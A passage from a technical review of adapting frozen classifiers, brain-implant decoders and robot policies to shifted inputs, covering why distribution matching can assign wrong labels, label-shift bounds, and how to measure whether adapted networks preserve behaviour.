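SHOT's two terms more than doubled accuracy but barely moved the features towards the originals. The retrained encoder had found other features that the frozen classifier could label correctly. Matching the mean and covariance gave slightly lower accuracy but brought the features much closer to the originals. SHOT also left the network badly calibrated, as expected from a loss that rewards confident predictions whether or not they are right. On CIFAR-100-C it raised accuracy from 36.4% to 67.0% but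 also raised the calibration error from 19.4 to 32.9 points. Bottom-up restoration reached 68.5% accuracy on the same data, with a calibration error of 14.5 points.

The worst of the 13 alterations shows the drawback of flexibility. The network was 3.8% accurate on it before adaptation, 15.3% after Feature Restoration, and 84.6% after the bottom-up version. Both methods minimise the same loss and can change the same layers, so the difference comes from the order of training, which affects the solution they reach. The full SHOT method averaged 55.1%, with a standard deviation of 23.5 points between runs that differed only in random seed.

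A flexible encoder also needs more data. Eastwood and colleagues reported in their 2021 version that, with five unlabelled examples per class instead of 400, accuracy on EMNIST fell from 73.4% to 48.3% with SHOT's two terms and from 86.2% to 78.0% with the bottom-up method. On the tissue slides from new hospitals, confidence training did as well as restoration when it had more than 15,000 images per class. With 50 per class, it did no better than recomputing the batch statistics (83.7%), while the bottom-up method reached 87.0%.

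These comparisons are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Eastwood and colleagues used a labelled validation set from the target to choose settings. They note that this is common practice but that such labels are rarely available in deployment.

### Zero loss and every label wrong

The case for a feature adapter depends on training finding the map that corrects the features, rather than another map that scores equally well. Distribution matching can fail completely to find the correct map.

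Suppose there are two features and four equally common classes. In the source, class A is centred at (1, 1), B at (−1, 1), C at (−1, −1) and D at (1, −1), each with the same small circular spread. The frozen classifier labels a feature vector by its corner. A new scanner rotates the features by 90 degrees anticlockwise, so A moves to B's corner, B to C's, C to D's and D to A's.

The target features again form four equal clusters at the same four corners, so their distribution is identical to the source's. A discriminator can therefore do no better than guess, and every histogram matches. Each target feature lies well inside a corner, so the classifier is as confident as on the source and predicts each class equally often. All three signals are as good as they can be on source data, so training on them would not move an adapter away from the identity if it starts there, even though the classifier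 gets every label wrong.

Rotating the features back would fix the labels, but it would not improve the match. A flexible adapter could send the four clusters to the four corners in 24 ways, all of which match perfectly, but only one gives the right labels.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed an even simpler case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ belong to class 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. If an encoder shifts both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1, their distributions are identical but their labels are opposite, so any classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 100%.

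Suppose we freeze the source classifier and apply an adapter A to the target features v. Both A(v) = v − 2 and A(v) = 1 − v reproduce the source distribution exactly, but the classifier labels every target example correctly with the second map and none with the first.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that identifies what the match leaves out:

target error ≤ source error + difference between the feature distributions + disagreement between the labelling rules.

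The third term is the average difference between the two domains' labels for the same feature, taken over whichever domain gives the smaller average. Matching can reduce the second term to zero, but measuring the third requires target labels. In the rotated square, the first two terms are zero and the third is 100%.

Real features are less symmetrical than four identical clusters. Classes differ in the shape of their clusters and in which other classes lie nearby, so a complete swap would seldom match as well as the correct map. ADDA's success on digits is consistent with this. Partial errors of this kind still occur, though. Liang and colleagues plotted target features after training with only the entropy and diversity terms, and found some of them in the wrong class's clusters. Tanwani (2020), in *DIRL*, calls this problem cross-label matching, as when apples from a simulator are matched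 with oranges from the real world.

Unequal class frequencies can also help. If the classes made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of both the source and the target data, swapping two clusters would spoil the match, and every signal except confidence could detect it. This works only if the class frequencies are the same in both datasets.

### When the classes are not equally common

A change in class frequencies, called label shift, causes a different failure. Suppose two classes each make up half the source data, and the frozen classifier labels the source perfectly. In the target, the first class makes up 90% and the second 10%. If the adapted target features match the source distribution exactly, the classifier must give each label to half of the target images. At least 40% of the target images then belong to the first class but get the second label.

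After adaptation, the error is at least 40% even if the new scanner is identical to the old one, in which case the original network would make no mistakes.

If the scanner is unchanged, the target features still form the two source clusters. At the first cluster, the best discriminator outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, because target features are more common there than source features. At the second it outputs 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. The encoder's loss is therefore 1.03 for a feature in the first cluster and 0.18 for one in the second, so training moves correctly placed features into the wrong cluster. The histogram loss behaves similarly. For a feature that separates the two classes, it is 0.44 when the labels are right, as calculated earlier, and zero when 40% are wrong. SHOT's diversity term is also lower for an even split (−0.69) than for the correct labels (−0.33).

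Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the two errors together:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (d(Y_s, Y_t) − d(Z_s, Z_t))².

Y_s and Y_t are the class frequencies in the two domains, and Z_s and Z_t are the distributions of the features that reach the classifier. The distance d is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the class frequencies are at least as far apart as the features. It shrinks as the features differ more, so it also covers imperfect matches. It holds even if each domain has its own encoder, so it applies to a network with a feature adapter on the target side. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it from two classes to any number.

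In the example, the midpoint of 50/50 and 90/10 is 70/30. The source frequencies diverge from it by 0.126 bits and the target frequencies by 0.168, an average of 0.147. If the features match perfectly, d(Z_s, Z_t) is zero and the bound is half of 0.147, or 7.3%.

This is far below 40% for two reasons. The bound must cover every way of dividing the errors between the domains. Zhao and colleagues derive it from the inequality

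√(source error) + √(target error) ≥ d(Y_s, Y_t) − d(Z_s, Z_t),

and turning the sum of roots into a sum of errors loses a factor of two when one of the errors is zero. Setting the source error to zero in the inequality itself gives a target error of at least 14.7%.

The rest of the gap comes from an earlier step, which uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a stand-in for the error. Counting images directly shows that a classifier that predicts 50/50 when the truth is 90/10 must be wrong at least 40% of the time, but the divergence between the two mixes is only 0.147. Zhao and colleagues say that their bound is not the tightest possible. In their example with reversed labels, the class frequencies are equal, so the bound is zero even though the errors add up to 100%.

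They also trained an adversarial network on digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy peaked in fewer than ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. The decline agrees with the theory, but it could also come from features settling into the wrong classes. Stopping at the peak would avoid most of the drop in accuracy, but finding the peak requires target labels.

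### Ruling out the wrong match

The matching loss cannot identify which cluster belongs to which class, so every remedy adds either an assumption or some labels.

One remedy is to give the adapter few parameters. An adapter that can only shift each feature and scale it by a positive number cannot swap the corners of the square. It also cannot undo the rotation, so the remedy assumes that the small family of maps contains the right one and excludes the wrong ones that match as well. A small adapter also helps against label shift because it cannot match the distributions exactly, and the 40% minimum applies only to an exact match. Suppose the common class lies at +1 and the other at −1, and the adapter can only add an offset. Matching the mean of the 90/10 target to that of the 50/50 source subtracts 0.8, which puts the classes at 0.2 and −1.8. If the clusters are tight, every label is still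 right, though the common class now lies close to the boundary.

Another remedy is to start the map near the identity and keep it there. ADDA starts the target encoder from the source encoder's weights because Tzeng and colleagues warn that a separate encoder without labels can quickly learn a degenerate solution. According to *Improved Techniques for Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (2018), this start also gives the target features some clustering by class from the beginning. Experiments by Gygli, Uijlings and Ferrari in *Towards Reusable Network Components by Learning Compatible Representations* (2021) suggest why the start matters. When they connected the lower layers of one network to the classifier of another, independently trained network, the predictions were random or systematically wrong. They propose starting both networks from the same weights as one way to make the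 parts compatible.

The assumption here is that each class begins closer to its own place in the source than to any other class's place. In the square, this holds for rotations of less than 45 degrees and fails beyond that. It also fails in Zhao and colleagues' example, where the wrong map, v − 2, only shifts the input, while the right one has to reverse it. The assumption may also have failed on real data for the three classes that ADDA never recovered, since none of their images began in the right place.

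For label shift, an engineer can estimate the new class frequencies and match the target features to a reweighted source, in which each class counts in proportion to its share of the target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights from the classifier's errors on the source and its predictions on the target. Let C be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that the classifier labels i and that belong to class j, and let μ be the shares of its predicted labels on the target. The weights are then

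w = C⁻¹μ.

Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time on each of two equally common source classes. The confusion matrix C has 0.45 on the diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere. On a 90/10 target, the classifier labels 82% of the images as the first class and 18% as the second. Solving for w gives class weights of 1.8 and 0.2. These weights turn the 50/50 source into the correct 90/10 mix, so an exact match to the reweighted source no longer forces any error.

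This calculation requires that C be invertible and that each class's features have the same distribution in both domains. The adapter is supposed to restore the second condition, which a new scanner violates. The estimate therefore improves only as the adapter does, and a poor first estimate can send training in the wrong direction. Reweighting also does not correct swapped classes. In the rotated square, the classifier predicts all four classes equally often, so all the weights are 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that an exact match to the reweighted source aligns every class, but they assume that each class occupies its own region of feature space, the same region in both domains, which rules out a swap.

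Matching each class separately addresses both failures. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that if the features of every class have the same distribution in both domains, the source and target errors together are at most twice the classifier's error on its worst source class. But without target labels, an engineer does not know which target images to match to which class. Most methods use the network's own confident predictions, assuming that these are mostly right. In the rotated square, the predictions are all confident and all wrong, so matching by class would reinforce the mistake. Even with correct labels, matching by class does not constrain how the adapter arranges features within each class. An adapter could swap two subtypes of tumour without affecting an output that only detects tumours, but another frozen output that names the subtype would then be wrong.

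A few target labels, or a few inputs recorded in both domains, supply the missing information. If the adapter for the square can only rotate, one labelled example identifies the right rotation, but if it can rearrange the clusters freely, it needs examples from three of the four classes. The labels must cover the classes that could be confused, and they must be correct, since each one determines which class a whole cluster is matched to.

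Tanwani tested this by adapting from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, one of the hardest transfers between digit collections. Five methods without target labels reached between 19.4% and 35.9% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. Tanwani's method uses one discriminator for all the features and another for each class, plus a loss that keeps the classes apart. The method reached 49.5% with one labelled house number per class, 68.3% with five and 83.7% with ten. A standard adversarial method with the same ten labels per class reached only 40.5%, so labels helped much more when the matching was class by class. Tanwani's method also trains the classifier on the labelled examples, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from better matching and how much from a better classifier.

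## Fixed brain decoders and robot policies whose inputs drift

In brain implants and robots, the frozen part of the system often produces movements instead of class labels. An implant turns neural activity into the motion of a cursor or limb, and a robot policy turns camera images into motor commands. Because movements unfold over time and respond to commands, they give an engineer without labels information that a batch of unlabelled slides does not contain.

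### How a brain decoder goes out of date

Some brain implants record from a grid of electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Each electrode picks up the firing of a few nearby neurons. A decoder, often a linear regression, estimates muscle activity or the intended velocity of a cursor from the firing rates. Over days the electrodes shift slightly in the tissue, so some neurons drop out of range and others come into it. The same intended movement then gives the decoder different inputs. This is a measurement shift in which the firing rates are the features, the decoder is h, and the brain and electrodes are a g that nobody can retrain.

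Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, measured this drift in 73 sessions over five years with one paralysed man, T5, who had 192 electrodes. Some of the drift changes only an electrode's average firing rate, and subtracting the new average corrects it. The rest changes which direction of movement an electrode responds to most strongly, and correcting it requires new decoder weights. Weights fitted to two halves of the same session differed by a median angle of 41 degrees. For sessions one to two weeks apart, the median was 71 degrees, where 90 would mean that the two sets of weights were unrelated.

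The standard remedy is to refit the decoder, often daily, while the user stops other activities and follows a prescribed series of targets. An aligner avoids this by keeping the decoder fixed and mapping the new firing rates back to signals from day 0, when engineers fitted the decoder.

### Three aligners on six monkeys

*Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* (Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2023) compared three aligners on recordings from six monkeys, each with 96 electrodes. The five tasks were two kinds of grip, pushing with the wrist, reaching in eight fixed directions, and reaching for randomly placed targets. The seven datasets each spanned about 30 to 100 days. The decoder was a linear filter that predicted muscle activity or hand velocity from the last 200 milliseconds of firing rates.

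Factor alignment, the simplest method, compresses each day's firing rates into ten numbers. It then finds the rotation that best matches each electrode's contribution to those numbers on the two days. This is the Procrustes problem again, with electrodes in place of paired inputs, so it works only if enough electrodes still record the same neurons.

ADAN, an earlier method from the same group, trains a small network to transform the new firing rates. Its discriminator compresses and reconstructs firing rates, and training makes the reconstruction errors of the transformed rates resemble those of the day-0 rates.

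Cycle-GAN, the third method, works on the full set of firing rates without compressing them. It trains one network, G₁, to turn new rates into day-0 rates and another, G₂, to do the reverse, each against its own discriminator. It also penalises the round-trip error |G₂(G₁(x)) − x|. This discourages G₁ from mapping two different patterns of activity to the same point, because G₂ could not recover both, but it does not prevent a rotation or a swap, which G₂ could undo.

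The table shows how far accuracy fell below that of a decoder refitted on the same day. Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in the movement that the decoder predicts, and it was about 0.72 on the day of fitting.

| Test | Cycle-GAN | ADAN | Factor alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day after fitting, all datasets | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| One day after fitting, one monkey, recording not cut into trials | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
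| All days, one monkey, 10 trials to fit the aligner | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.26 |

Without an aligner, the fixed decoder lost accuracy in every task, sometimes substantially within a few days. All three aligners reduced this loss, but it still grew with time, and over long gaps they usually didn't match a refitted decoder. Ma and colleagues suggest that the monkeys may have changed how they moved, since different muscles can produce the same hand position. They found some evidence of such changes, mainly in one of the gripping tasks. An aligner can't correct for muscle patterns that the day-0 decoder never learned to predict.

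The aligners' accuracy levelled off at about 40 trials of data, and both adversarial methods did better with 20 trials than factor alignment did with 120. Cycle-GAN took 98 seconds to train, compared with 11.5 seconds for factor alignment.

None of the aligners trains on recorded movements, but Ma and colleagues used them to choose which version of each adversarial aligner to report. They trained each one for 400 passes and reported the version that gave the best decoder accuracy on held-out trials. A paralysed user produces no movements to base that choice on, so the reported accuracies are probably somewhat optimistic. This matters most for ADAN, which lost accuracy with large batches or high learning rates, whereas Cycle-GAN was much less sensitive to its settings.

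A decoder depends on only part of the day-0 signals, so Ma and colleagues also checked whether the aligners had restored the signals themselves. In one monkey, an electrode that was active on day 0 had lost its neuron by day 95, and both adversarial aligners reconstructed its old activity from the other electrodes. Another electrode had picked up a new neuron, and the aligners suppressed that neuron's activity. A map can correct for a lost neuron because many neurons carry overlapping information about the same movement.

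The reconstructed activity resembled that of day 0 separately for each direction the monkey pushed. This is better evidence than a match between whole distributions, which could occur even if an aligner had rotated the directions. Activity for a push to the left would then look like the old activity for a push upwards. The published comparison by direction shows only three example electrodes. Across all electrodes, a measure of the distance between the two days' distributions fell from 1.42 to 0.19 with ADAN and 0.09 with Cycle-GAN, close to the 0.06 between parts of a single day.

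### Updating the decoder instead

Wilson and colleagues refit the decoder instead of changing the firing rates, using labels that they infer from the cursor's path. The out-of-date decoder moves the cursor, and a statistical model infers which target the user was probably heading for. The model divides the screen into a 20 × 20 grid and assumes that the target stays in the same cell from one 20-millisecond step to the next with probability 0.999, and that the cursor tends to move towards the target with some scatter in direction. It then computes the most probable sequence of targets from the whole path. If the cursor wobbles for a second but drifts steadily towards the top right corner, the model places the target there, and every moment of that second becomes a labelled example. A regression then fits new decoder weights, giving more weight to moments whose inferred targets are more certain.

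On 239 pairs of T5's sessions, this method, ADAN and factor alignment each reached 89 to 91% of a refitted decoder's score after a single adaptation, compared with 78% for correcting the averages alone. The old decoder still worked to some extent on these pairs. All three methods failed when the best decoder weights had turned by more than about 90 degrees.

Adapting every day from the previous session keeps each change small. Wilson and colleagues tested this in a simulated user whose signals drifted for 60 days at the rate they had measured in participant T5. A trial ended after 10 seconds if the cursor had not reached the target.

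| Method | Average seconds per target on day 60 |
|---|---|
| Day-0 decoder, never adapted | 9.6 |
| Factor alignment, straight back to day 0 | 8.6 |
| Inferred targets, one update from day 0 | 7.9 |
| Inferred targets, updated every day | 1.5 |
| Decoder refitted every day with true targets | 1.5 |

Daily factor alignment was much better than a single jump, but it took about twice as long per target as the refitted decoder, and in some sessions the cursor was uncontrollable. The method multiplies the daily rotation estimates together, so their small errors accumulate. If the errors were independent and typically 5 degrees, they would add up to about 39 degrees after 60 days (5 × √60). Larger datasets kept the method from adding new errors but did not remove old ones.

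Wilson and colleagues suspect that the activity is too symmetrical to reveal the mistake. A user moves the cursor in every direction, so the neural signals for velocity form a roughly circular cloud, which looks nearly the same after any rotation. The rotated square was a constructed example of the same ambiguity, in which the distributions matched perfectly but a classifier got every label wrong. Electrodes that still record the same neurons can show which rotation is correct, but their number falls with time.

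Inferred targets resolve the ambiguity because the user can see the cursor. When a badly rotated decoder sends the cursor off course, the user steers it back and eventually reaches the intended target. In recordings replayed offline, the user can't react, which may explain why the method fails there once the drift is too large.

T5 then used the system over 28 days with no supervised refitting and with gaps of up to two weeks between sessions. The method refitted the decoder after each block of cursor control, several times in a session. Control stayed relatively stable, and the method beat both factor alignment and the day-0 decoder with corrected averages. Factor alignment often failed to improve on the day-0 decoder. Neural drift is not always steady. On day 28, T5's signals had partly returned to their original pattern, and the day-0 decoder needed 3.6 seconds per target, down from 6.8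 on day 14. The live test had one participant and did not include Cycle-GAN.

### Is freezing the decoder the problem?

Those results are evidence against matching distributions, but only weak evidence against freezing the decoder. A linear aligner can be merged into the linear decoder above it, like the speech adapters described earlier. The cursor decoder has only two rows of weights, for horizontal and vertical velocity. Unless these rows are parallel, some linear aligner can turn the decoder into any other linear decoder. Training an unrestricted aligner through the frozen decoder on the inferred targets could therefore give the same cursor movements as refitting the decoder. Factor alignment fell behind because its training signal contained too little information about the intended movement.

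Braun, Fauth and colleagues (2024) use this equivalence in *A brain machine interface framework for exploring proactive control of smart environments*. They compute a linear alignment between two days' data and merge it into the old decoder's weights, so that a small chip can run the resulting decoder directly on the raw signals.

For the same reason, freezing the decoder does not protect anything by itself when cursor velocity is the only output. Freezing matters more when several decoders read the same signals. T5's system used a separate decoder for clicks, and refitting the cursor decoder would not fix the click decoder. An aligner that actually restored the day-0 firing rates would work for both.

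*From monkeys to humans* (Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues, 2023) compared a reused decoder with a new one. The goal was to predict muscle activity for a paralysed man, whose own muscles could not supply the training data. The researchers fitted a decoder to a monkey's neural and muscle recordings, then aligned the man's neural signals with the monkey's, using trials in which both pushed, or tried to push, in the same direction. The frozen decoder gave accurate predictions, but a new decoder fitted directly from the man's signals to the monkey's muscle activity was consistently more accurate. Both were scored on agreement with the monkey's muscle activity, since there was no correct answer for the man. Matched trials let the source recordings serve as labels for a new decoder, so an engineer who has them needs some other reason to keep the old one.

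### Invariance Through Latent Alignment

A robot policy that works from images usually has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of features, and a policy head, which turns the features into an action. Changing the background, lighting or camera position alters the images but not the physics or the task. In *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) froze the policy head and retrained the encoder, without rewards or paired images from the new setting.

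The robot first moved at random in the source environment, and the features and actions were stored. It then moved at random in the target environment, and the encoder was trained against a discriminator, as in ADDA, so that the new features resembled the stored ones. Moving at random in both environments keeps the mix of situations similar, which reduces the equivalent of label shift. Random movement may never reach situations that a skilled policy visits, but it worked well enough in these tests.

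The training signal also has a second part, the dynamics-consistency loss:

‖P(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + ‖Q(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖².

Here z_t and z_{t+1} are the features before and after action a_t. The network P predicts z_{t+1} from z_t and a_t, and Q predicts a_t from z_t and z_{t+1}. Both learn from the source recordings and stay fixed while the encoder changes, so the encoder must produce features that change with actions as the source features did.

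This excludes some wrong maps that distribution matching does not. For example, suppose a policy pushes a cart towards the centre of a track with positions from −1 to 1. In the source, the feature equals the position, and an action of 0.1 moves the cart by 0.1. A new camera films from the other side of the track, which reverses the feature's sign. If the cart is at position x as often as at −x, the feature's distribution does not change. The identity map, A(v) = v, then matches the distributions as well as the correct map, A(v) = −v. With the identity map, the policy pushes the cart to the end of the track.

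Suppose the cart is at 0.3 and moves by 0.1. Under the identity map, the feature goes from −0.3 to −0.4, but P predicts −0.2, an error of 0.2. Q infers an action of −0.1 instead of 0.1, also an error of 0.2. The loss is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, compared with zero under the correct map.

The dynamics loss alone would also allow A(v) = −v + 0.5, because every step still has the right size and direction. Distribution matching rules out that map because the feature would no longer be centred on zero. A wrong map can still pass both tests if it affects something that actions never change. For example, if a feature records which of two equally common coloured discs is the goal, swapping the colours changes neither the feature's distribution nor its response to any action.

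Yoneda and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks with altered backgrounds, colours or camera positions. The table gives the average total reward per episode for DrQ-v2, one of three policies they adapted. DrQ-v2 scored about 960 in the unaltered environments.

| What changed | No adaptation | Both losses | Discriminator only | Dynamics loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
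| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the discriminator. Removing the dynamics loss made almost no difference, and using it alone was worse than not adapting. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that the altered images may have left the transitions between features largely intact, so the loss had little to correct. When the features are far from the source's, P and Q also receive inputs unlike their training data, and their errors can push the encoder in the wrong direction. None of the image changes was designed to create an ambiguity like that of the reversed camera, and the encoder started from its source weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where the dynamics loss should matter most.

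A policy trained in simulation had to move a real robot arm's gripper to a red disc on a table. Before adaptation, it kept moving the gripper to the same edge of the table wherever the disc was, and succeeded in 15% of 20 trials. After adaptation, it succeeded in around 90%.

All these figures measure task success, defined as the tip of the gripper overlapping the disc in the camera image. Two policies can get the same reward with quite different movements. The method also has no reliable stopping point, because further training sometimes lowers the reward and the robot can't observe the reward in the new setting.

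### From images to physical states

*Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Park and Lee, 2026) presents AIDA, a method that freezes a policy trained in simulation on exact joint angles and velocities. The target environment provides only images, so the adapter has to infer the physical state from them. Because the policy's inputs have a known physical meaning, the adapted features can be compared with the correct ones.

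A single image does not determine the state. For example, a picture of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging, so a map could get every direction wrong and still produce plausible states. AIDA's map therefore takes the previous state estimate and action along with the new image. Its discriminator compares whole sequences of states and actions with the source data, so it can detect a sequence in which the pendulum swings left while its angle moves right. Another loss penalizes errors when a decoder reconstructs the image from the inferred state.

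With few target images, these signals leave much of the map undetermined. AIDA adds training data by simulating ahead from an inferred state: the frozen policy repeatedly chooses an action, and a frozen dynamics model predicts the next state. A second discriminator stops the simulation when the predicted states no longer resemble those inferred from target images. For each state it keeps, AIDA generates the corresponding image, infers the state from that image, and penalises any difference from the original state. On a hopping robot, this flexible stopping point worked better than every fixed simulation length, and the fixed lengths were no better than not simulating.

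Park and Lee used 50 recorded runs of each task, a sixth as many as earlier work used. They compared AIDA with CODAS, the method it builds on. The table shows the total reward as a share of what the original policy earns from exact states.

| Task | CODAS | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Hopping (Hopper) | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Swimming (Swimmer) | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Two-legged walking (Walker2d) | 0.04 | 0.06 |
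| Balancing a pole | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Reaching with a robotic hand | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Reaching with a robotic arm | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These are averages of three runs, and for running, hopping and swimming the difference is smaller than the variation between AIDA's runs. Performance also depended heavily on the amount of target data. With ten recorded runs instead of 50, AIDA's share on the running task fell from 0.81 to 0.18, and CODAS's fell from 0.71 to 0.06.

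The error in the inferred states is a more direct test of whether the map restored the right features, because the frozen policy would act as before if the states were exact. AIDA had the lowest error on every task. On the walking task its error was 18% lower than that of CODAS, but the robot still earned only 6% of the original reward. A walking robot falls over after small mistakes, and each mistake leads to states further from those the policy was trained on. With plain regression on paired images and states, the robot earned 10%, also a failure.

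The test conditions were favourable in that the source and target data came from the same expert policy in the same simulator, so the physics and the mix of states matched by design. On a real robot either could differ, and a dynamics model that was wrong about the target would train the map on false transitions.

### Moving the source features to the target

*UniLatent* (2026) reverses the direction of the adaptation. It uses demonstrations recorded on one robot arm to train a policy for another arm, which looks different and hides different parts of the scene. A frozen DINOv2, the general image model mentioned earlier, encodes the new robot's images. A second copy, for the old robot's images, learns to reproduce the frozen model's features by direct matching on pairs of rendered images that show the two robots in the same scene with their grippers in the same position. A new policy is trained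 on the old robot's demonstrations, encoded by the second copy, and then runs on the new robot's images, encoded by the frozen original. Because the rendered pairs show which poses correspond, the method doesn't rely on matching distributions.

Sun and colleagues found this direction better for CORAL, and it has the same limitation for a feature adapter. The method trains the policy after the alignment, so it reuses old demonstrations but does not preserve an old policy.

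In simulation, the old robot was a Franka arm and the new ones were an xArm and a Sawyer. The tasks were closing a box lid, putting a cup into a bowl and pushing a ball into a goal. Over 100 trials for each combination, the policy succeeded 76.0% of the time on the new robots, without any demonstrations from them. A version that decoded the aligned features into images of the new robot and trained a policy on those images reached 44.5%. With the same DINOv2 encoder for both robots and no alignment, the success rate averaged about 12%, so general-purpose features alone were not enough to handle the change of robot.

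The choice of pairs had a large effect on task success. Most of the roughly 100,000 rendered pairs covered the workspace broadly, and about a fifth used gripper positions from other manipulation tasks. When the training objective stayed the same but the positions came from unconstrained sampling, success at closing the lid fell from 93% to 60% on the xArm and from 81% to 32% on the Sawyer.

On real robots, the policy also received ten demonstrations per task from the new arm. It then succeeded in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 23 for a method that edits the old robot out of the images and 11 for training on those demonstrations alone. Success again depended only on the outcome, not on how the arm moved. In the simulated box task, for instance, the lid had to end up within 14 degrees of closed.

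## What it means to preserve behaviour, and how to measure it

Most of the results so far are scores for accuracy or task success. To say that an adapted network preserves behaviour can mean more than that, and the phrase covers four separate claims:

- The network's outputs on source data stay the same.
- Each target input gets the output that its source counterpart (the same content recorded in the old way) would have got.
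- Properties other than accuracy survive. Examples are calibration, resistance to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause an error, and the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.
- All of this also holds for kinds of input that were missing from the adaptation data.

A network can satisfy one of these claims but not the next. Suppose a classifier of tissue slides uses a single feature v and outputs a tumour probability of 1/(1 + e^(−v)), so it labels a slide "tumour" when v is positive. On the old scanner, v is 1 for tumours and −1 for normal tissue.

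If a new scanner reverses the sign of v, and the system applies an untrained adapter (the identity) to new slides only, the outputs on old slides stay exactly the same but every new slide gets the wrong label.

If the new scanner instead shrinks v to 0.1 and −0.1, the correct adapter multiplies v by ten, and each new slide gets exactly the same output as its old counterpart. But the network is now much less resistant to tampering, because changing the scanner's reading by 0.2 flips any label, whereas on the old scanner this took a change of more than 1.

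Suppose the adaptation data contain only breast tissue, for which a second feature is always zero. An adapter that deletes this feature can pass every test of accuracy, calibration and resistance on breast slides, but if lung tumours show up only in that feature, the adapted network will miss all of them.

An adapter that succeeds on every kind of target input can still change the network's outputs on source inputs. If an old slide passes through the adapter that multiplies by ten, its tumour probability rises from 73% to 99.995%. An adapter that correctly undoes a sign reversal would give every old slide the wrong label.

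### The separable calibrator

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Light-weight calibrator*, aimed to adapt a network to a target domain while keeping its accuracy on the source, because a device that moves between environments may return to the one it was trained for. They ran the released code of three existing methods and tested the results on both domains. After adaptation from USPS to MNIST digits, ADDA's accuracy was close to their method's on the target but 5% lower on the source. CyCADA, which translates images as well as matching features, did much better than ADDA on the target but lost a lot of accuracy on the source.

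Their calibrator is a small network that adds a correction to each image before a frozen classifier receives it. It is a form of input translation, trained without target labels. Two discriminators, one for pixels and one for the classifier's features, learn to sort images into four groups: source, target, calibrated source and calibrated target. The calibrator learns to make the discriminators classify both calibrated groups as source. To do this, it must correct target images but can leave source images unchanged.

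Every image passes through the calibrator in use, so the system never has to identify which domain an image came from.

On three transfers between digit collections, the calibrated classifier averaged 96.6% accuracy on the target, compared with 88.5% for ADDA and 94.2% for CyCADA. A harder test used a frozen network that had learned to label the parts of street scenes from a video game, with real streets as the target. With the calibrator, the network labelled 84.0% of pixels correctly, compared with 82.3% for CyCADA and 94.3% for a network trained on labelled real streets. The calibrator had 0.24% as many weights as the frozen network.

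The evidence that source behaviour survived is weaker. For the street scenes, Ye and colleagues illustrate it with example images rather than scores. Training also never compares a calibrated source image with its original. It only pushes calibrated source images to look like source images as a group, and they still would if the calibrator turned some threes into eights and equally many eights into threes. Ye and colleagues limited the size of the correction, and their best street-scene result came from a limit so small that a person might not notice the change. But adversarial inputs can alter a network's predictions with changes that small, and Ye and colleagues compare the calibrator to an adversarial attack on the discriminators.

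A stricter signal compares each source image with itself. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, add low-rank adapters throughout a frozen vision transformer and train them on pairs of clean and corrupted images. One part of their loss, which they call quietness, is

Σ_l w_l ‖f′_l(x) − f_l(x)‖² + λ ‖o′(x) − o(x)‖²,

where x is a clean image, f_l(x) is the average feature vector after block l of the original network, o(x) is its vector of class scores, and the primes mark the adapted network. The weights w_l and λ set how much each term counts. This loss is zero only if the adapters leave each clean image's average features and scores as they were, so swapping threes and eights would raise it.

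### Misjudging the domain

The alternative is to switch the adapter on only for target inputs. If the file records which scanner produced a slide, this keeps the source outputs exactly the same. If a detector has to infer the domain, the effect of its mistakes depends on the map. With the sign-reversing scanner, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time causes 5% wrong labels in both domains, even with a perfect classifier and a perfect adapter. With the shrinking scanner, the same mistakes change the confidence but not the labels. An old tumour slide gets 99.995% instead of 73% when it is wrongly sent through the adapter, and a new one gets 52% when it skips the adapter.

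Detectors are likely to make most of their mistakes on mild shifts, where the two domains overlap, and adaptation is also most likely to do harm there. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C (15 corruptions at five severities each). Recomputing the batch statistics raised average accuracy by 12.2 points. But each method lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate.

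Confusing two target domains may do less harm when they are similar. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski et al., 2025) adapts a vision transformer by subtracting the average target feature just before the frozen classifier. In its experiments, an average computed on one corruption often worked on a related one, such as another kind of noise or blur.

### Confidence, attacks and unfamiliar inputs

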